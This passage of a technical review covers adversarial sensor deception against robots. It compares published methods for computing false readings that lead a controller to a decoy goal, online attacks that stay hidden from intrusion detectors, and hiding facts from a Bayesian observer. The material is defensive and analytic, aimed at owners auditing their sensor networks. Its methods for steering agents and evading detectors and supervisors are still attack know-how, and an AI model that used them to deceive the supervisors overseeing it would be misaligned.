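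Their tool was faster than two MILP methods. On a model of a robot in a hallway, a method by Kumar and Zilberstein needed 900 seconds to find a memoryless policy that reaches the target in about 22.2 steps on average. The new tool examined all memoryless policies in less than a second, and the best took 18.5 steps on average. The two models differed slightly, so the step counts are not exactly comparable. On a grid problem from Winterer and colleagues, the tool matched the best MILP result within 1 second, while the MILP method took 2.8 seconds, and the tool found a better controller after 389 seconds. Andriushchenko and colleagues attribute part of the advantage to evaluating each policy with a dedicated algorithm, which solves the linear equations faster than a MILP solver does. The same advantage should apply to sensor alteration, because the equations for a fixed alteration are also easy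 to solve.

The method works less well when there are many readings, and it failed to find a good controller on a model with 1,645 of them. The default search skips some options to save time, which in one benchmark made it miss a better controller that the full search found. An adversary may accept that risk, but an owner who needs an upper bound has to run the full search.

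## What have the experiments shown?

In the one layout that Rahmani and colleagues studied in detail, a single false reading raises the probability of misleading the robot from 0.085 to 0.720. Their program also solved much larger grids, but always with the same eight readings. They wrote it in Python and ran Gurobi on a Windows computer with a Core i9 processor and 32 GB of memory. All the results come from calculations on models, without a physical robot.

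### The grid study

The robot has to deliver an item from the bottom left cell of a 5 × 5 grid, (0, 0), to the top right cell, (4, 4). The first number is the column and the second is the row. The centre cell, (2, 2), is hazardous, and the adversary uses it as the decoy goal. Once the robot enters the centre cell or the top right cell, it stays there.

A move takes the robot to the intended cell with probability 0.8 and to each of the two cells at right angles to the intended direction with probability 0.1. If the edge of the grid blocks one of these sideways moves, the other has probability 0.2.

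Seven range sensors produce the readings o₀ to o₆ in the cells they cover, and all other cells give a blank reading. The controller, which has three memory nodes, sends the robot east at o₀, o₁, o₄ and o₆ and north at o₂, o₃ and o₅. At a blank reading, it appears to keep the robot's current heading, although the published descriptions of this rule conflict. With a budget of 1, the adversary can change one reading.

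| Budget | Alteration found | New command compared with the row above | Misleading probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | – | 0.085 |
| 1 | o₁ to o₃ | North instead of east at o₁ | 0.720 |
| 2 | o₁ to o₅, o₂ to o₀ | East instead of north at o₂ | 0.861 |
| 3 | o₁ to o₅, o₂ to o₀, o₆ to o₂ | North instead of east at o₆ | 0.862 |
| 4 | o₁ to o₂, o₂ to o₆, o₅ to o₁, o₆ to o₃ | East instead of north at o₅ | 0.864 |

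Budgets above 4 bring no further gain. The solver replaces o₁ with o₃ in one row, o₅ in the next and o₂ in the last, but the choice doesn't matter because the controller goes north for all three readings.

With truthful sensors, the robot reaches its own goal with probability 0.915 and the decoy with probability 0.085, so it always ends in one of the two cells. This is also true under every alteration, so even with four false readings the robot reaches its own goal with probability 0.136.

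The figure of 0.085 also confirms that the code set z to 0 at the robot's goal, a condition missing from the printed program. Without this condition, the result would have been 1 even with a budget of 0.

### Why the first change does most of the work

The first change accounts for about four fifths of the total increase because of the layout. Rahmani and colleagues describe the most direct route to the decoy under this alteration, which runs east from (0, 0) through (1, 0) to (2, 0), then north through (2, 1) to (2, 2). The only false reading is o₁, so the sensor that produces it must guard (2, 0), where the robot turns. That cell is on the robot's normal path along the bottom row and directly below the decoy.

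With truthful sensors, the robot continues east at (2, 0) and passes under the hazard, entering it only if it slips or turns north at the wrong time or place. It turns north in the decoy's column when given the false reading. Each of the four moves succeeds with probability 0.8, so this route alone has probability 0.8⁴ = 0.4096. Routes with at least one slip make up the other 0.31.

The controller's memory helps the adversary here. No sensor appears to cover (2, 1), so the robot keeps the northward heading it took from the false reading. One false reading therefore determines two moves. A robot that instead went east at every blank would leave the column one cell short of the decoy.

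The second change turns the robot east at o₂, where it would normally go north, and adds 0.141. Little is left to gain after that. The controller never commands a move west or south, so a robot that has passed the decoy can return only by slipping. The third change adds just 0.001, which Rahmani and colleagues attribute to routes through the blank cells beside the sensor that produces o₆. They give the probability of these routes as the sum of 0.001 × 0.01ⁿ from n = 1. That sum is about 0.00001, but starting at n = 0 gives the 0.00101 that they report, which fits the observed increase.

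The table also shows that this grid is an easy case for the adversary. In terms of the robot's commands, each best alteration is the previous one plus one more change. The greedy method, starting with o₁ and adding the best next change each time, would therefore have found an equally good alteration at every budget. Rahmani and colleagues do not mention this. The knapsack example shows that greedy choice can fail, but the grid study includes no robot for which the adversary needs an exact solver.

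### The knapsack run

Rahmani and colleagues also ran their program on the world built from five knapsack items, and it found the best alteration. The program had 59,373 variables and 236,477 constraints, and Gurobi solved it in 0.099 seconds (the paper omits the unit, so seconds is an assumption).

The number of variables matches the size of this world:

59,373 = 9⁵ + 9² + 9 × 3 × 9.

Of the variables, 9⁵ are the products, 9² determine the reports, and 9 × 3 × 9 hold the probabilities of reaching the decoy. Since there are 9⁵ products, the run did not use the shortcut of creating them only for pairs of states where the second can follow the first. Only 21 of the 81 pairs meet that condition, so the shortcut would have removed about three quarters of the products.

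The short solving time is weak evidence about hard instances, because the program has tens of thousands of variables but involves only five real decisions, one for each item.

The run's correct answer is a useful check on the budget constraint and the objective. Rahmani and colleagues write that the run verifies the correctness of their algorithm, but this is too strong. Every run in this world ends after two moves, so the test cannot reveal an error in how the program handles loops. In particular, it does not test the case where an alteration creates a new trap, and the printed program gives a wrong answer in that case.

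### Larger grids

To test how the program scales, Rahmani and colleagues enlarged the grid to 15 × 15, 25 × 25, 35 × 35 and 45 × 45 cells. They mention six instances but list only five sizes, including the original. They kept the arrangement, the number of sensors and the sensors' range the same. The largest program had more than 1.6 million variables and more than 6.2 million constraints. The program for the 5 × 5 grid would have about 18,000 variables if the same size formula applies.

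The paper gives the times only as graphs. Judging by the axes, the program for the largest grid took very roughly 100 seconds to write out and 40 seconds to solve for the best alteration. If so, a more compact formulation might save more time than a faster solver.

These runs show that the method can handle a few thousand states, which is useful to an owner with a large map but few sensors. They do not show how it handles many readings. With eight readings, there are 8⁸, or about 16.8 million, possible alterations, whether the grid has 25 cells or 2,025. A larger grid makes each alteration's success harder to calculate, but it does not increase the number of possible alterations, which is what makes the problem NP-hard.

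A test of the hard part of the problem would keep the grid fixed, add sensors, and set a budget that allows many changes but not all the useful ones. The controller would also need more than the three distinct responses to sensor readings that it has in the published grid.

Rahmani and colleagues do not report the budget they used for the larger grids, although it affects how hard the attack is to compute, since with a budget of 0 the solver has nothing to choose. They also do not report the misleading probabilities, so we cannot tell whether the attack still works on those grids. If the layout grows in proportion, the direct route to the decoy on the 45 × 45 grid takes 44 moves instead of four. The probability that all 44 succeed is 0.8⁴⁴, or about 0.00005. The total probability of reaching the decoy must be higher, because slips in opposite directions can cancel out, but a robot that drifts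 off its row may miss the altered sensor altogether.

*Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) raises a similar doubt about small maps. There, a defence for learning agents performed poorly on a 5 × 5 grid even without an attack. The suggested explanation is that the attacker's budget of one cell is large for such a small map, but no experiment tested this on a larger grid.

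### What one layout can and cannot tell us

The probability of misleading the agent depends on where the sensors are and how the controller responds to them, but Rahmani and colleagues varied neither. The probability would be much lower in a 4 × 4 grid that Winterer and colleagues used as a benchmark. Their robot starts at random in one of 14 cells that all give the same reading, so a memoryless policy has to make the same move in each. The best such policy without random choices always moves right and reaches the goal from only three of the cells. If that goal were a decoy, an adversary able to impose any fixed response would succeed about 21 per cent of the time (3/14), compared with 86 per cent in the 5 × 5 grid.

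The high figures in the 5 × 5 grid therefore show that a sensor network can have a severe weakness at a single point, but they don't show that most networks do. An owner would have to run the calculation on their own network to find out whether it has one.

Winterer and colleagues also tested their program more broadly, on seven benchmarks and against three other solvers. They repeated the runs with time limits from 5 to 60 seconds to find out how good an early answer would be. Rahmani and colleagues did not compare their program with any other method, such as enumeration or a heuristic. This is a serious gap, because once equivalent readings are taken into account, enumeration would have only 939 alterations to check in the grid with a budget of 4.

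Results on a related design problem suggest that such a comparison can change the conclusion. *Scaling Observation-aware Planning in Uncertain Domains* (Zvizdenco, Bosquetti and colleagues, 2026) studies how to choose an agent's sensors under a budget so that it can still reach its goal quickly. In one example, an agent starts in a random cell of a 3 × 3 grid and has to reach a corner. With a sensor in every cell, it needs 2.25 steps on average. Two well-placed sensors give the same average, because the agent can move down where it detects one and right everywhere else.

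Earlier work solved this problem by translating it into equations or logical formulas for a general-purpose solver. Zvizdenco and colleagues first made that approach about a thousand times faster. They then replaced it with a guided enumeration of possible sensor arrangements, which was about another thousand times faster and handled instances about a hundred times larger. These gains may not carry over to sensor alteration, because their agent may choose actions at random and their solvers are not MILP solvers. But the result is a reason to test a large optimisation program against enumeration before assuming it is the best method.

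### Later work and physical robots

Nobody appears to have replicated the study of Rahmani and colleagues. As of October 2025, Rahmani's publication list included the paper as a preprint and mentioned neither code nor a follow-up. Anyone repeating the grid study would have to resolve contradictions between the paper's text and its diagram of the controller. The text lists o₄ among both the eastward and the northward readings and omits o₅, while the diagram assigns o₄ and o₅ to one direction each. In the diagram, the robot always goes east at a blank reading. In the text, it goes east if the last sensor reading was o₀, o₁, o₃ or o₄, and north otherwise. Neither rule fits the direct route to the decoy, on which the robot has to go north at a blank after receiving o₃. The text's rule would fit if o₃ were a misprint for o₆, because the robot would then keep its heading at a blank.

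The nearest independent work, from about the same time, is *Optimal Control of Sensor-Induced Illusions on Robotic Agents* (Medici, LaValle and Sakçak, 2025). It considers a robot that works out its position from the strength of the signals from three towers. At distance d from a tower that transmits with strength s, the robot measures s/(1 + d²). For example, if the robot assumes that s is always 100, it expects to measure 10 at a distance of 3. If the adversary raises the tower's strength to 500, the robot measures 50 there and calculates that its distance is 1. By adjusting all three towers, the adversary can make the robot calculate any chosen position.

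In the first simulation, the robot starts at (20, 30) and its goal is (40, 40), while the adversary wants it at (0, 0). After 31 steps, the robot is at the adversary's destination and calculates that it has reached its own. In the second, the robot accepts a new position estimate only if it is close to the previous one. The adversary still succeeds, but it has to shift the estimate gradually and needs 64 steps.

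These simulations support the general idea that false readings can lead a robot to a chosen place, but they do not replicate the grid study. In Medici and colleagues' setup, the adversary sees the robot's true position and changes the signals at every step, the robot's moves never fail, and the attack has no fixed total budget. The two simulations also mainly illustrate a mathematical result, since Medici and colleagues prove that the method works for the simpler robot.

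Experiments with physical robots have tested a different kind of deception. *Reality as a simulation of reality* (Shell and O'Kane, 2019) examines when robots can be given sensor readings from a world other than the one they are in, and demonstrates such an illusion on the Robotarium, a laboratory of small mobile robots. Even the more efficient of the approaches it compares slowed things down by a factor of about 9. The formulation of Rahmani and colleagues avoids this slowdown because the adversary makes all the changes before the robot sets out, so each false reading arrives as promptly as a true one. A physical test would be needed to show whether someone could alter real beacons or range sensors that reliably.

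## What changes when the attacker chooses each false reading during the run?

An attacker who acts during the run can report different false readings in two states that give the same true reading. Suppose a robot without memory moves from its start to one of two junctions, with probability 1/2 each, and its sensor reads red at both. At the first junction, north leads to the decoy and east to the robot's own goal. At the second, the directions are swapped. An offline attacker, who fixes the alteration before the run, must replace red with the same reading at both junctions, so the robot makes the same move at both and reaches the decoy with probability 0.5. An online attacker who can see which junction the robot is at can report a colour that sends it north at the first and a different colour that sends it east at the second, so it reaches the decoy with probability 1.

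The online attacker's advantage comes from seeing the state. With only the true readings, it would get red at both junctions and could do no better than 0.5.

### The attacker's own decision process

The best online attack is also much easier to compute. McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, proved that an attacker can find it in polynomial time if the agent follows a fixed policy. Because such an agent is part of the attacker's environment, the attacker faces a Markov decision process (MDP), which is a POMDP whose decision-maker sees the state.

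Their attacker can interfere at four points in each step, by changing the world's state, the agent's reading, its action or its reward. The MDP splits each step at these points, and its state records what has happened in the step so far. The record begins as s, becomes (s, o) when the sensors produce a reading, (s, o, a) when the agent acts, and (s, o, a, r) when the world produces a reward. At each point, the attacker picks from a set of allowed changes, which can depend on everything in the record. The attacker can discard the record when the next step begins. The number of possible records is polynomial in the size of the original problem, so standard algorithms can solve the MDP in polynomial time.

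For an attacker who can falsify only readings, the process is smaller. The state determines the true reading, and the memory node and the report determine the action, so the attacker needs to consider only pairs (s, n) of a world state and a memory node. McMahan and colleagues likewise add the agent's memory to the state when its policy uses past readings. Let F(s) be the set of reports that the attacker can make in state s. It receives a reward of 1 when the world first enters the decoy goal and nothing otherwise, so its expected reward is the misleading probability. The highest achievable probability z(s, n) is 1 if s is in the decoy goal, and otherwise

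z(s, n) = max Σ P(s, γ(n, o′), s′) z(s′, δ(n, o′)),

where the maximum is over all reports o′ in F(s) and the sum over all states s′. These are the equations of the product chain, except that the attacker now chooses the best report separately for each pair. It doesn't need access to the robot's memory. It knows the starting node, the controller and its own reports, from which it can work out the current node.

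McMahan and colleagues give later rewards less weight, whereas the misleading probability has no deadline. A linear program handles this case. Meira-Góes, Kwong and Lafortune, in *Synthesis of Sensor Deception Attacks for Systems Modeled as Probabilistic Automata*, use one for a closely related problem. Adapted to the robot, it minimises the sum of all z(s, n), subject to z = 1 in the decoy goal, z ≥ 0 everywhere, and

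z(s, n) ≥ Σ P(s, γ(n, o′), s′) z(s′, δ(n, o′)) for every report o′ in F(s).

Minimising sets z to 0 in trapped states, so the online program does not need the offline program's extra constraints. On Rahmani and colleagues' largest grid, the online program is about as large as the compact version of the offline program, but it has no whole-number variables.

An attack built from the solution can fail if the attacker picks just any report that leads to the highest value, although Meira-Góes, Kwong and Lafortune state that any such choice works. In the earlier example with two neighbouring cells, a robot in the eastern cell goes to the decoy if it reads blue and back west if it reads green. Both cells have the value 1, because the attacker can still report blue on the next visit. An attacker who reports green every time therefore keeps the robot in cells with the highest value, but the robot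 never reaches the decoy. To avoid this, the attacker should choose, among the equally good reports, one that brings the robot closer to the decoy on a route made up of such reports.

An online attacker can also adapt to the controller's memory. In an earlier example, swapping o₁ and o₂ misled a memoryless robot with probability 0.90, but the probability was only 0.736 if the controller reversed its rule after receiving o₀ twice. An online attacker restores the probability to 0.90 by swapping the readings until the controller reverses its rule, then reporting them truthfully.

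McMahan and colleagues tested their method on a 10 × 10 grid with lava cells. The agent earns 1 for each step at its goal and loses 20 each time it enters lava. In a run of 20 steps, its best policy earns 3 without an attack. The attacker can act only in two unguarded corners of the grid, where it can falsify every reading. The best attack reduces the agent's total to −100, the equivalent of entering lava five times. This attacker aims to harm the agent rather than lead it to a chosen place, but the two problems differ only in the reward used in the MDP.

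The attacker also does not need to know the world or the agent's policy in advance. McMahan and colleagues show that it can learn a nearly optimal attack from a polynomial number of interactions. A base that faces a single intruder would have no chance to practise, but the owner of a sensor network could use the method for an audit, repeating the run as often as necessary.

### Why this does not contradict NP-hardness

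The hardness proof for free alterations assumes that the attacker must alter a reading the same way everywhere. In the world built from a 3-SAT formula, an offline attacker must decide once whether to report x₄ as T or F, but an online attacker can report it as T where the literal is x₄ and as F where it is "not x₄". The agent then reaches the decoy from every clause even if the formula is unsatisfiable, so solving the online problem doesn't show whether the formula is satisfiable.

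The knapsack proof relies on the total budget, which McMahan and colleagues' attacker doesn't have. The set F(s) limits what the attacker can report at each step, but not how often it can lie. In the five-item example, it can falsify whichever item reading the agent encounters, and succeeds with probability 0.5 instead of 0.25.

The polynomial-time result also requires the attacker to see the state. An attacker that receives only the true readings, but can make the agent take any action at any time, faces the same problem as an agent that plans in a POMDP with unlimited memory. No algorithm can solve that problem in every case.

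The linear program also gives an owner an upper bound on offline attacks. The search method of Andriushchenko and colleagues starts from the same bound when adapted to sensor alteration.

### A total budget

A budget can also apply to an online attack as a whole. Each report of o′ in place of o adds c(o, o′) to the run's total, which must never exceed B. An offline attack adds c(o, o′) only once for each altered reading, but it does so even for readings that the robot never meets. Either kind of attack can therefore be better for a given budget.

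In the example with u and v, a false report at u raises the chance of reaching the decoy from there from 0.1 to 0.9, and one at v sends the robot back to s₀. If each false report costs 1, the best results are:

| Budget | Offline | Online |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.736 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.867 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.893 |

With a budget of 1, the online attacker waits to see where the robot goes. If the robot goes to v, the attacker sends it back to s₀, where it has a 0.08 chance of reaching the decoy with truthful sensors. The total chance of reaching the decoy is therefore 0.72 + 0.2 × 0.08 = 0.736. With a budget of 2, the offline attacker can swap the two readings permanently, while the online attacker may use up its budget after a few loops.

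To compute the online results, we add the remaining budget b to the state of the MDP. In (s, n, b), the attacker can make only reports that cost at most b, and each report reduces b by its cost. In the example, the value at s₀ with budget b is z_b = 0.72 + 0.2 z_{b−1}, starting from z₀ = 0.08. If all costs are whole numbers, there are |S||N|(B + 1) states, or 30,375 for the largest grid with a budget of 4.

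McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, studied budgets of this kind for decision-makers in general. They proved that a policy that ignores how much of the budget it has already used can be arbitrarily worse than the best one. If the costs have few enough digits, adding the total cost so far to the state makes the problem solvable in polynomial time. In general, the problem is NP-complete even with one state and two actions, because it includes the knapsack problem as a case where the decision-maker takes or skips each item in turn.

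Their proof does not cover sensor attacks, but a similar construction does. We place the items along a corridor so that the agent can meet several in one run. In the original knapsack world it meets only one, and a budget of 7 covers any single false reading. At item i, the agent leaves the corridor with probability q_i and otherwise continues to the next item. If it leaves, it goes to the safe state when the reading is true and to the decoy when the reading is false. An agent that passes the last item is safe. We choose the q_i so that the overall probability of leaving at item i is v_i/(2V).

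False readings in this corridor do not affect how far the agent gets, and some runs pass every item. The total cost of the items the attacker plans to falsify must therefore fit within the budget, as in the knapsack problem. With the five items and a budget of 7, the best result is again 0.25. Finding the best online attack under a total budget is therefore NP-hard, although the costs in this proof may need many digits.

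Random costs make the problem even harder. Suppose the robot continues towards the decoy only if the attacker supplies certain false readings, each of which has a cost. The first costs 1 or 3 with equal probability. The attacker then chooses between a route that costs 3 and one that costs 1 or 6 with equal probability. If the budget is 5, the attacker should choose the first route when the first reading costs 1 and the second route when it costs 3, which succeeds with probability 0.75. Making the same choice in both cases succeeds with probability only 0.5. *The Odds of Staying on Budget* (Haase and Kiefer, 2014) uses these numbers to show that the best decision can depend on how much of the budget has already been used.

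Haase and Kiefer prove that, for a process without loops, deciding whether a strategy can stay within a budget with a given probability is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. It contains NP and is probably larger. The result carries over to online attacks, though neither paper mentions this, because we can design a world where the robot goes to safety whenever a certain reading is true, so the attacker must spend some of the budget to falsify it. With loops, the problem is still solvable in exponential time, but Haase and Kiefer leave open whether a single budget limit can require exponential time. All these results assume costs with many digits. If B is a small whole number, the method that tracks the remaining budget is fast.

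An attacker who can slightly exceed the budget B can also round costs down, as McMahan and Zhu do, so that there are fewer possible totals. In a simple version for runs of at most H steps, the attacker rounds each cost down to a multiple of εB/H. This lowers the total by less than εB and leaves only about H/ε possible totals, or 5,000 for 50 steps and an ε of 1 per cent. The resulting attack is at least as successful as the best one within the budget and, in this example, costs at most 1 per cent more than B. Its success rate therefore also gives the owner an upper bound on what an attacker with budget B could achieve in that many steps.

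### A limit on the average cost

The problem becomes easy again if only the expected cost of a run must stay within B. Let y(q, o′) be the expected number of times that the attacker reports o′ in the pair q = (s, n). The attacker maximises the probability of entering the decoy, which is linear in these numbers, under two kinds of constraint:

- The total expected cost, Σ c(O(s), o′) y(q, o′), is at most B.
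- For each pair q outside the decoy, the sum of y(q, o′) over all reports is at most the expected number of arrivals in q, counting the start of the run as an arrival.

The second constraint uses "at most" so that the attacker can give up on a run and report truthfully from then on, assuming true reports are free. This is a linear program with one variable for each pair and report. Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues developed methods for such problems with several objectives in *Quantitative Multi-Objective Verification for Probabilistic Systems* (2011) and added them to the software tool PRISM.

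The best attack may now have to be random. In the example with u and v, an expected budget of 1 allows the attacker to falsify the reading at every visit to u and at half the visits to v, chosen at random. This misleads the robot with probability 0.80, compared with 0.736 under a strict budget of 1, but about 9 per cent of runs use more than 1. McMahan and Zhu object to expected budgets because a car can use only the fuel it actually has. For the same reason, an expected budget suits an attacker who pays an energy bill over many runs better than one with a single battery.

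*Synthesis of Optimal Multiobjective Attack Strategies for Controlled Systems* (2022) looks for an attack with the highest chance of bringing a system into an unsafe state, while keeping the cost as low as possible instead of setting a budget. Minimizing the cost is a stochastic shortest path problem, where the aim is to find the lowest-cost way to reach a target when moves have random outcomes.

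### Attacks on supervisory control

Online attacks have a longer history in supervisory control, where an attacker deletes true events from the sequence that the supervisor receives or inserts false ones. *Modeling and Control of Discrete Event Systems under Joint Sensor-Actuator Cyber Attacks* (Zheng, Shu and Lin, 2022) describes these attacks as replacing an event with a string of events. An empty string deletes the event, a single different event replaces it, and the true event followed by another is an insertion. In this form, a sensor alteration always replaces a given event with the same single event.

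Meira-Góes and colleagues (2020) represent the interaction between attacker and supervisor as a graph. Each state in the graph combines the system states that the attacker considers possible with the state of the supervisor and its intrusion detector. An algorithm first builds the graph with every possible insertion and deletion. It then removes the states in which the detector has detected the attack, and keeps removing states from which the attacker can no longer be sure of avoiding detection until none are left. Any path to an unsafe state in the remaining graph gives an undetected attack.

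If the system can interrupt the attack at any moment, pruning the graph takes time quadratic in the graph's size. When the attacker sees every event, the graph has at most 2|X||Q| states, where |X| is the number of system states and |Q| the number of states of the supervisor with its detector. When some events are invisible to the attacker, the limit is 2^(|X|+1)|Q|. With 20 system states and 10 supervisor states, the limit is 400 in the first case and about 21 million in the second. As with the robot, the attack is much harder to compute when the attacker cannot see the true state.

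The result also depends on how fast the attacker can act. In one example, deleting an event is too risky if the system can react at any moment, because the system's next event would set off the detector. An attacker who can insert a false event before the system reacts can delete the true one safely.

These attacks count as successful if they can reach an unsafe state, however unlikely that is. Meira-Góes, Kwong and Lafortune add probabilities to the system's events and look for the attack with the highest chance of reaching an unsafe state. Their attacker sees the system's state, tracks the supervisor's state, and can send only events that are possible in the supervisor's current state. The linear program described above finds the best attack in polynomial time.

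The paper illustrates the method with a robot in a 2 × 2 grid with an obstacle in one cell. The attacker can falsify only the event "moved east". When the robot moves east from its starting cell, the attacker deletes this event, so the supervisor still records the robot in the starting cell and allows it to go north, into the obstacle. If the robot goes north first, the supervisor sends it back south and the attacker gets another chance. The attack therefore succeeds with probability 1. Under a different supervisor, which is equally safe without an attack, the best attack succeeds with probability only 1/2.

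We can add the requirement to stay undetected to the beacon robot example in the same way. If the robot has a detector with finitely many states, we include the detector's state in the MDP and treat every state in which the detector has gone off as a failure for the attacker. This multiplies the number of states in the MDP by the number of detector states, so the problem can still be solved in polynomial time.

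An attack that avoids impossible sequences can still be detected. Fahim, Oliveira and Meira-Góes (2025), in *Enhancing sensor attack detection in supervisory control systems modeled by probabilistic automata*, consider a self-driving car that must not move forward when it is one cell behind another car. An attacker inserts a false reading of two cells, and the car drives into the car in front. A distance of two cells is possible, so a detector that checks only for impossible sequences misses the attack. But the attack changes how often certain sequences occur, and a detector that compares those frequencies with the normal probabilities can catch it.

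## How hard is it to hide readings or disguise a route instead?

Hiding readings or disguising a route is in general no easier than leading a robot to a decoy goal. The problem is NP-hard even for an attacker who can only hide readings, and finding an optimal disguise for a route is probably harder still. A deceiver can also leave the sensors alone and behave in a way that looks normal. Planning such behaviour is easy if the observer sees all of it, but NP-hard if the observer sees only part.

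| Deception | Who is deceived | What the deceiver may change | What the deceiver optimises | How hard it is | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading to a decoy | A robot with a fixed controller | Readings, by one fixed map within a budget | Probability of reaching the decoy | NP-hard, even if alterations are free | Mixed-integer linear program |
| Hiding facts | An observer who predicts by Bayes' rule | Visibility of up to k facts | Error in the prediction | NP-hard to approximate within any polynomial factor | Simple ranking in linear networks |
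| Disguising a route | A security system that checks routes | Readings, by one fixed map | Cost of the alteration | PSPACE-complete | Integer program |
| Acting deceptively | A supervisor who expects a certain policy | The agent's own actions | Difficulty of detection | NP-hard if the supervisor sees only part | Convex optimisation, exact only if the supervisor sees everything |

### Hiding readings from the robot

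The problem stays hard even if the attacker can only hide beacons, by reporting them as blank. In the world built from a 3-SAT formula, the controller plays "true" at the spare reading T and "false" at any other. If the blank reading takes the place of T, hiding x₄ makes the agent play "true" wherever x₄ occurs, and leaving x₄ visible makes it play "false". The attacker can still produce every assignment without reporting a false colour, so the proof and its consequences for approximation still hold. Rahmani and colleagues do not consider this restriction.

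### Hiding facts from an observer who reasons

The robot's controller has a fixed response to a blank, whereas a more sophisticated victim would estimate what is missing. *Deception through Half-Truths* (Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik, 2020) considers an observer who does this by Bayes' rule. There are n independent facts about today, each 0 or 1, and fact j is 1 with prior probability p_j. Another n variables describe tomorrow, and each depends on some of today's facts.

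The attacker sees all of today's values and hides up to k of them. The observer sees the rest and predicts tomorrow's values. The observer doesn't suspect an attacker, so it treats hidden values as missing and assigns them their prior probabilities. The attacker wants the prediction to be either as wrong as possible or as close as possible to one the attacker has chosen.

Suppose a plant shuts down tomorrow if any alarm sounds today, and each alarm sounds with probability 0.01. One has sounded, so the shutdown is certain. If the attacker hides that alarm, the observer puts the probability of a shutdown at 0.01.

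Estornell and colleagues prove that hiding can distort beliefs almost as much as any lie could. In their construction, tomorrow's state follows one distribution if all of today's values are 0 and a completely different one if at least one is 1. Each of today's n values is 1 with probability ln(n)/n. With 1,000 values, that probability is about 0.0069, so about seven values are 1 on average. The probability that none is 1 is about 0.001.

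The attacker hides the ones. If seven of 1,000 values are ones, the observer sees 993 zeros and seven gaps. The observer wrongly assumes that the gaps are there by chance, and so calculates that they are all zeros with probability 0.9931⁷, or about 0.95. Before seeing anything, the same observer was 99.9 per cent sure that at least one value was 1. For 1,000 facts, the average distortion is at least 95 per cent of the maximum, and it approaches the maximum as the number of facts, n, grows. The attacker in the proof may hide all n values, but hiding the few ones is enough.

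This network was designed to be vulnerable, and hiding may achieve much less in others. The observer's prior limits the error, though Estornell and colleagues do not state this. The observer still gives the true combination of hidden values its prior probability. If that is 0.5, an outcome that is certain to happen keeps a probability of at least 0.5 in the observer's prediction. So hiding causes large errors only when the observer would have found the hidden values surprising.

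### Why the best choice of facts is hard to find

Estornell and colleagues prove the problem is hard by reducing SAT to it. SAT is like 3-SAT but allows any logical formula. Each of the formula's n variables becomes a fact about today whose value is 1 but whose prior probability of being 1 is only 1/2^(2n). One of tomorrow's variables is 1 exactly when today's values make the formula true, and the others are always 0.

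The observer knows that a visible fact is 1 but considers a hidden one almost certainly 0. Choosing which facts to hide therefore amounts to choosing an assignment in which visible variables are true and hidden ones are false. Take the formula "(x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁ or not x₂)", which is true when exactly one variable is true. Both facts are actually 1, so the formula is false. With two variables, the prior probability that each fact is 1 is 1/16. If the attacker hides x₂, the observer believes with probability 15/16 that the formula is true. Hiding x₁ as well reduces this to 30/256, or about 0.12, because the observer now thinks both variables are probably false.

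In general, hiding the right facts raises the observer's belief that the formula is true to at least (1 − 1/2^(2n))^n, which is very close to 1. If the hidden facts do not correspond to a satisfying assignment, the belief is at most 1/2^n. An algorithm that guaranteed even 1/n³ of the optimum would therefore reveal, for large n, whether the formula is satisfiable. (The case where all variables are true needs a separate check, because the formula is then already true and the attacker wants to make it look false.) So no polynomial-time algorithm guarantees any polynomial fraction of the optimum unless P equals NP. Estornell and colleagues extend this to randomised algorithms, assuming they cannot solve every NP problem quickly.

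The problem description in this proof has to contain the formula itself, since a table of how tomorrow depends on n facts would have 2^n rows. Such compact descriptions also make it hard to evaluate a given choice of what to hide, a difficulty the decoy problem does not have. If every fact has prior probability 1/2 and the attacker hides them all, the observer's exact prediction is the share of assignments that satisfy the formula. Computing this share is at least as hard as SAT, because it is above 0 exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

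### Networks where hiding is easier to plan

Estornell and colleagues call a network additive if each of tomorrow's variables depends only on how many of the facts it is linked to are 1. For example, a person's vote might depend only on how many friends support a candidate. Even in additive networks, choosing what to hide can be as hard as finding the k people in a social network with the most friendships among them.

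The proof turns each person into a fact and each friendship into one of tomorrow's variables, which is 1 only if both friends' facts are 1. All facts are 0, but the observer expects each to be 1. Hiding the facts of k people makes the observer expect a 1 for every friendship among them, so the best choice is the group of k people with the most friendships among themselves.

Estornell and colleagues conclude that, unless P equals NP, additive networks have no polynomial-time approximation scheme, which could come as close to the optimum as desired. This overstates what was known about the friendship problem. Subhash Khot's standard proof that it has no such scheme relies on the stronger assumption that some NP problem takes randomised algorithms more than 2^(n^ε) steps for some ε above 0.

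A simple algorithm guarantees at least 1/n of the optimum, where n is the number of tomorrow's variables, if more ones among the linked facts never make a variable less likely to be 1. For each variable, it hides the facts whose hiding most shifts the prediction in the desired direction, and it then keeps the best of the n resulting choices. The guarantee holds because the most strongly affected variable contributes at least 1/n of what all n could contribute together. The printed algorithm first hides the values that the observer most expected, which would change the prediction least. This must be a misprint, because the proof requires the opposite order.

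With 50 variables, the algorithm is guaranteed to achieve only 2 per cent of the optimum. Estornell and colleagues therefore combine it with a greedy algorithm that repeatedly hides whichever fact most improves the result. The greedy method did very well on random networks, but it can fail badly. Suppose hiding each fact in one half of the network brings a tiny gain, while hiding facts in the other half brings a large gain only when all of them are hidden. A greedy attacker who can hide half the facts will hide those in the first half and miss the large gain. On networks designed to cause such failures, the combined method did about as well as the first algorithm alone.

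The problem is easy when the network is linear, meaning the probability of each of tomorrow's variables is a weighted sum of today's values. Hiding fact j replaces its value x_j with p_j in every sum. If a_ij is the weight of fact j for variable i, the prediction for i changes by a_ij(p_j − x_j), whatever else the attacker hides. Each fact therefore has a fixed score, and the attacker hides the k facts with the highest positive scores. If some facts took more effort to hide than others and the attacker's total effort were limited, choosing which to hide would be a knapsack problem.

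The published formula for the score is wrong for facts with the value 1, because it uses p_j, while hiding such a fact changes the prediction in proportion to 1 − p_j. Suppose an outcome depends on two facts with weight 1/2 each, both are 1, and their prior probabilities of being 1 are 0.9 and 0.1. Hiding the first lowers the prediction from 1 to 0.95, and hiding the second lowers it to 0.55. The published formula scores the first at 0.45 and the second at 0.05, so it picks the first, even though hiding the second lowers the prediction more. The method still takes polynomial time with the correct score.

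### Disguising a forbidden route

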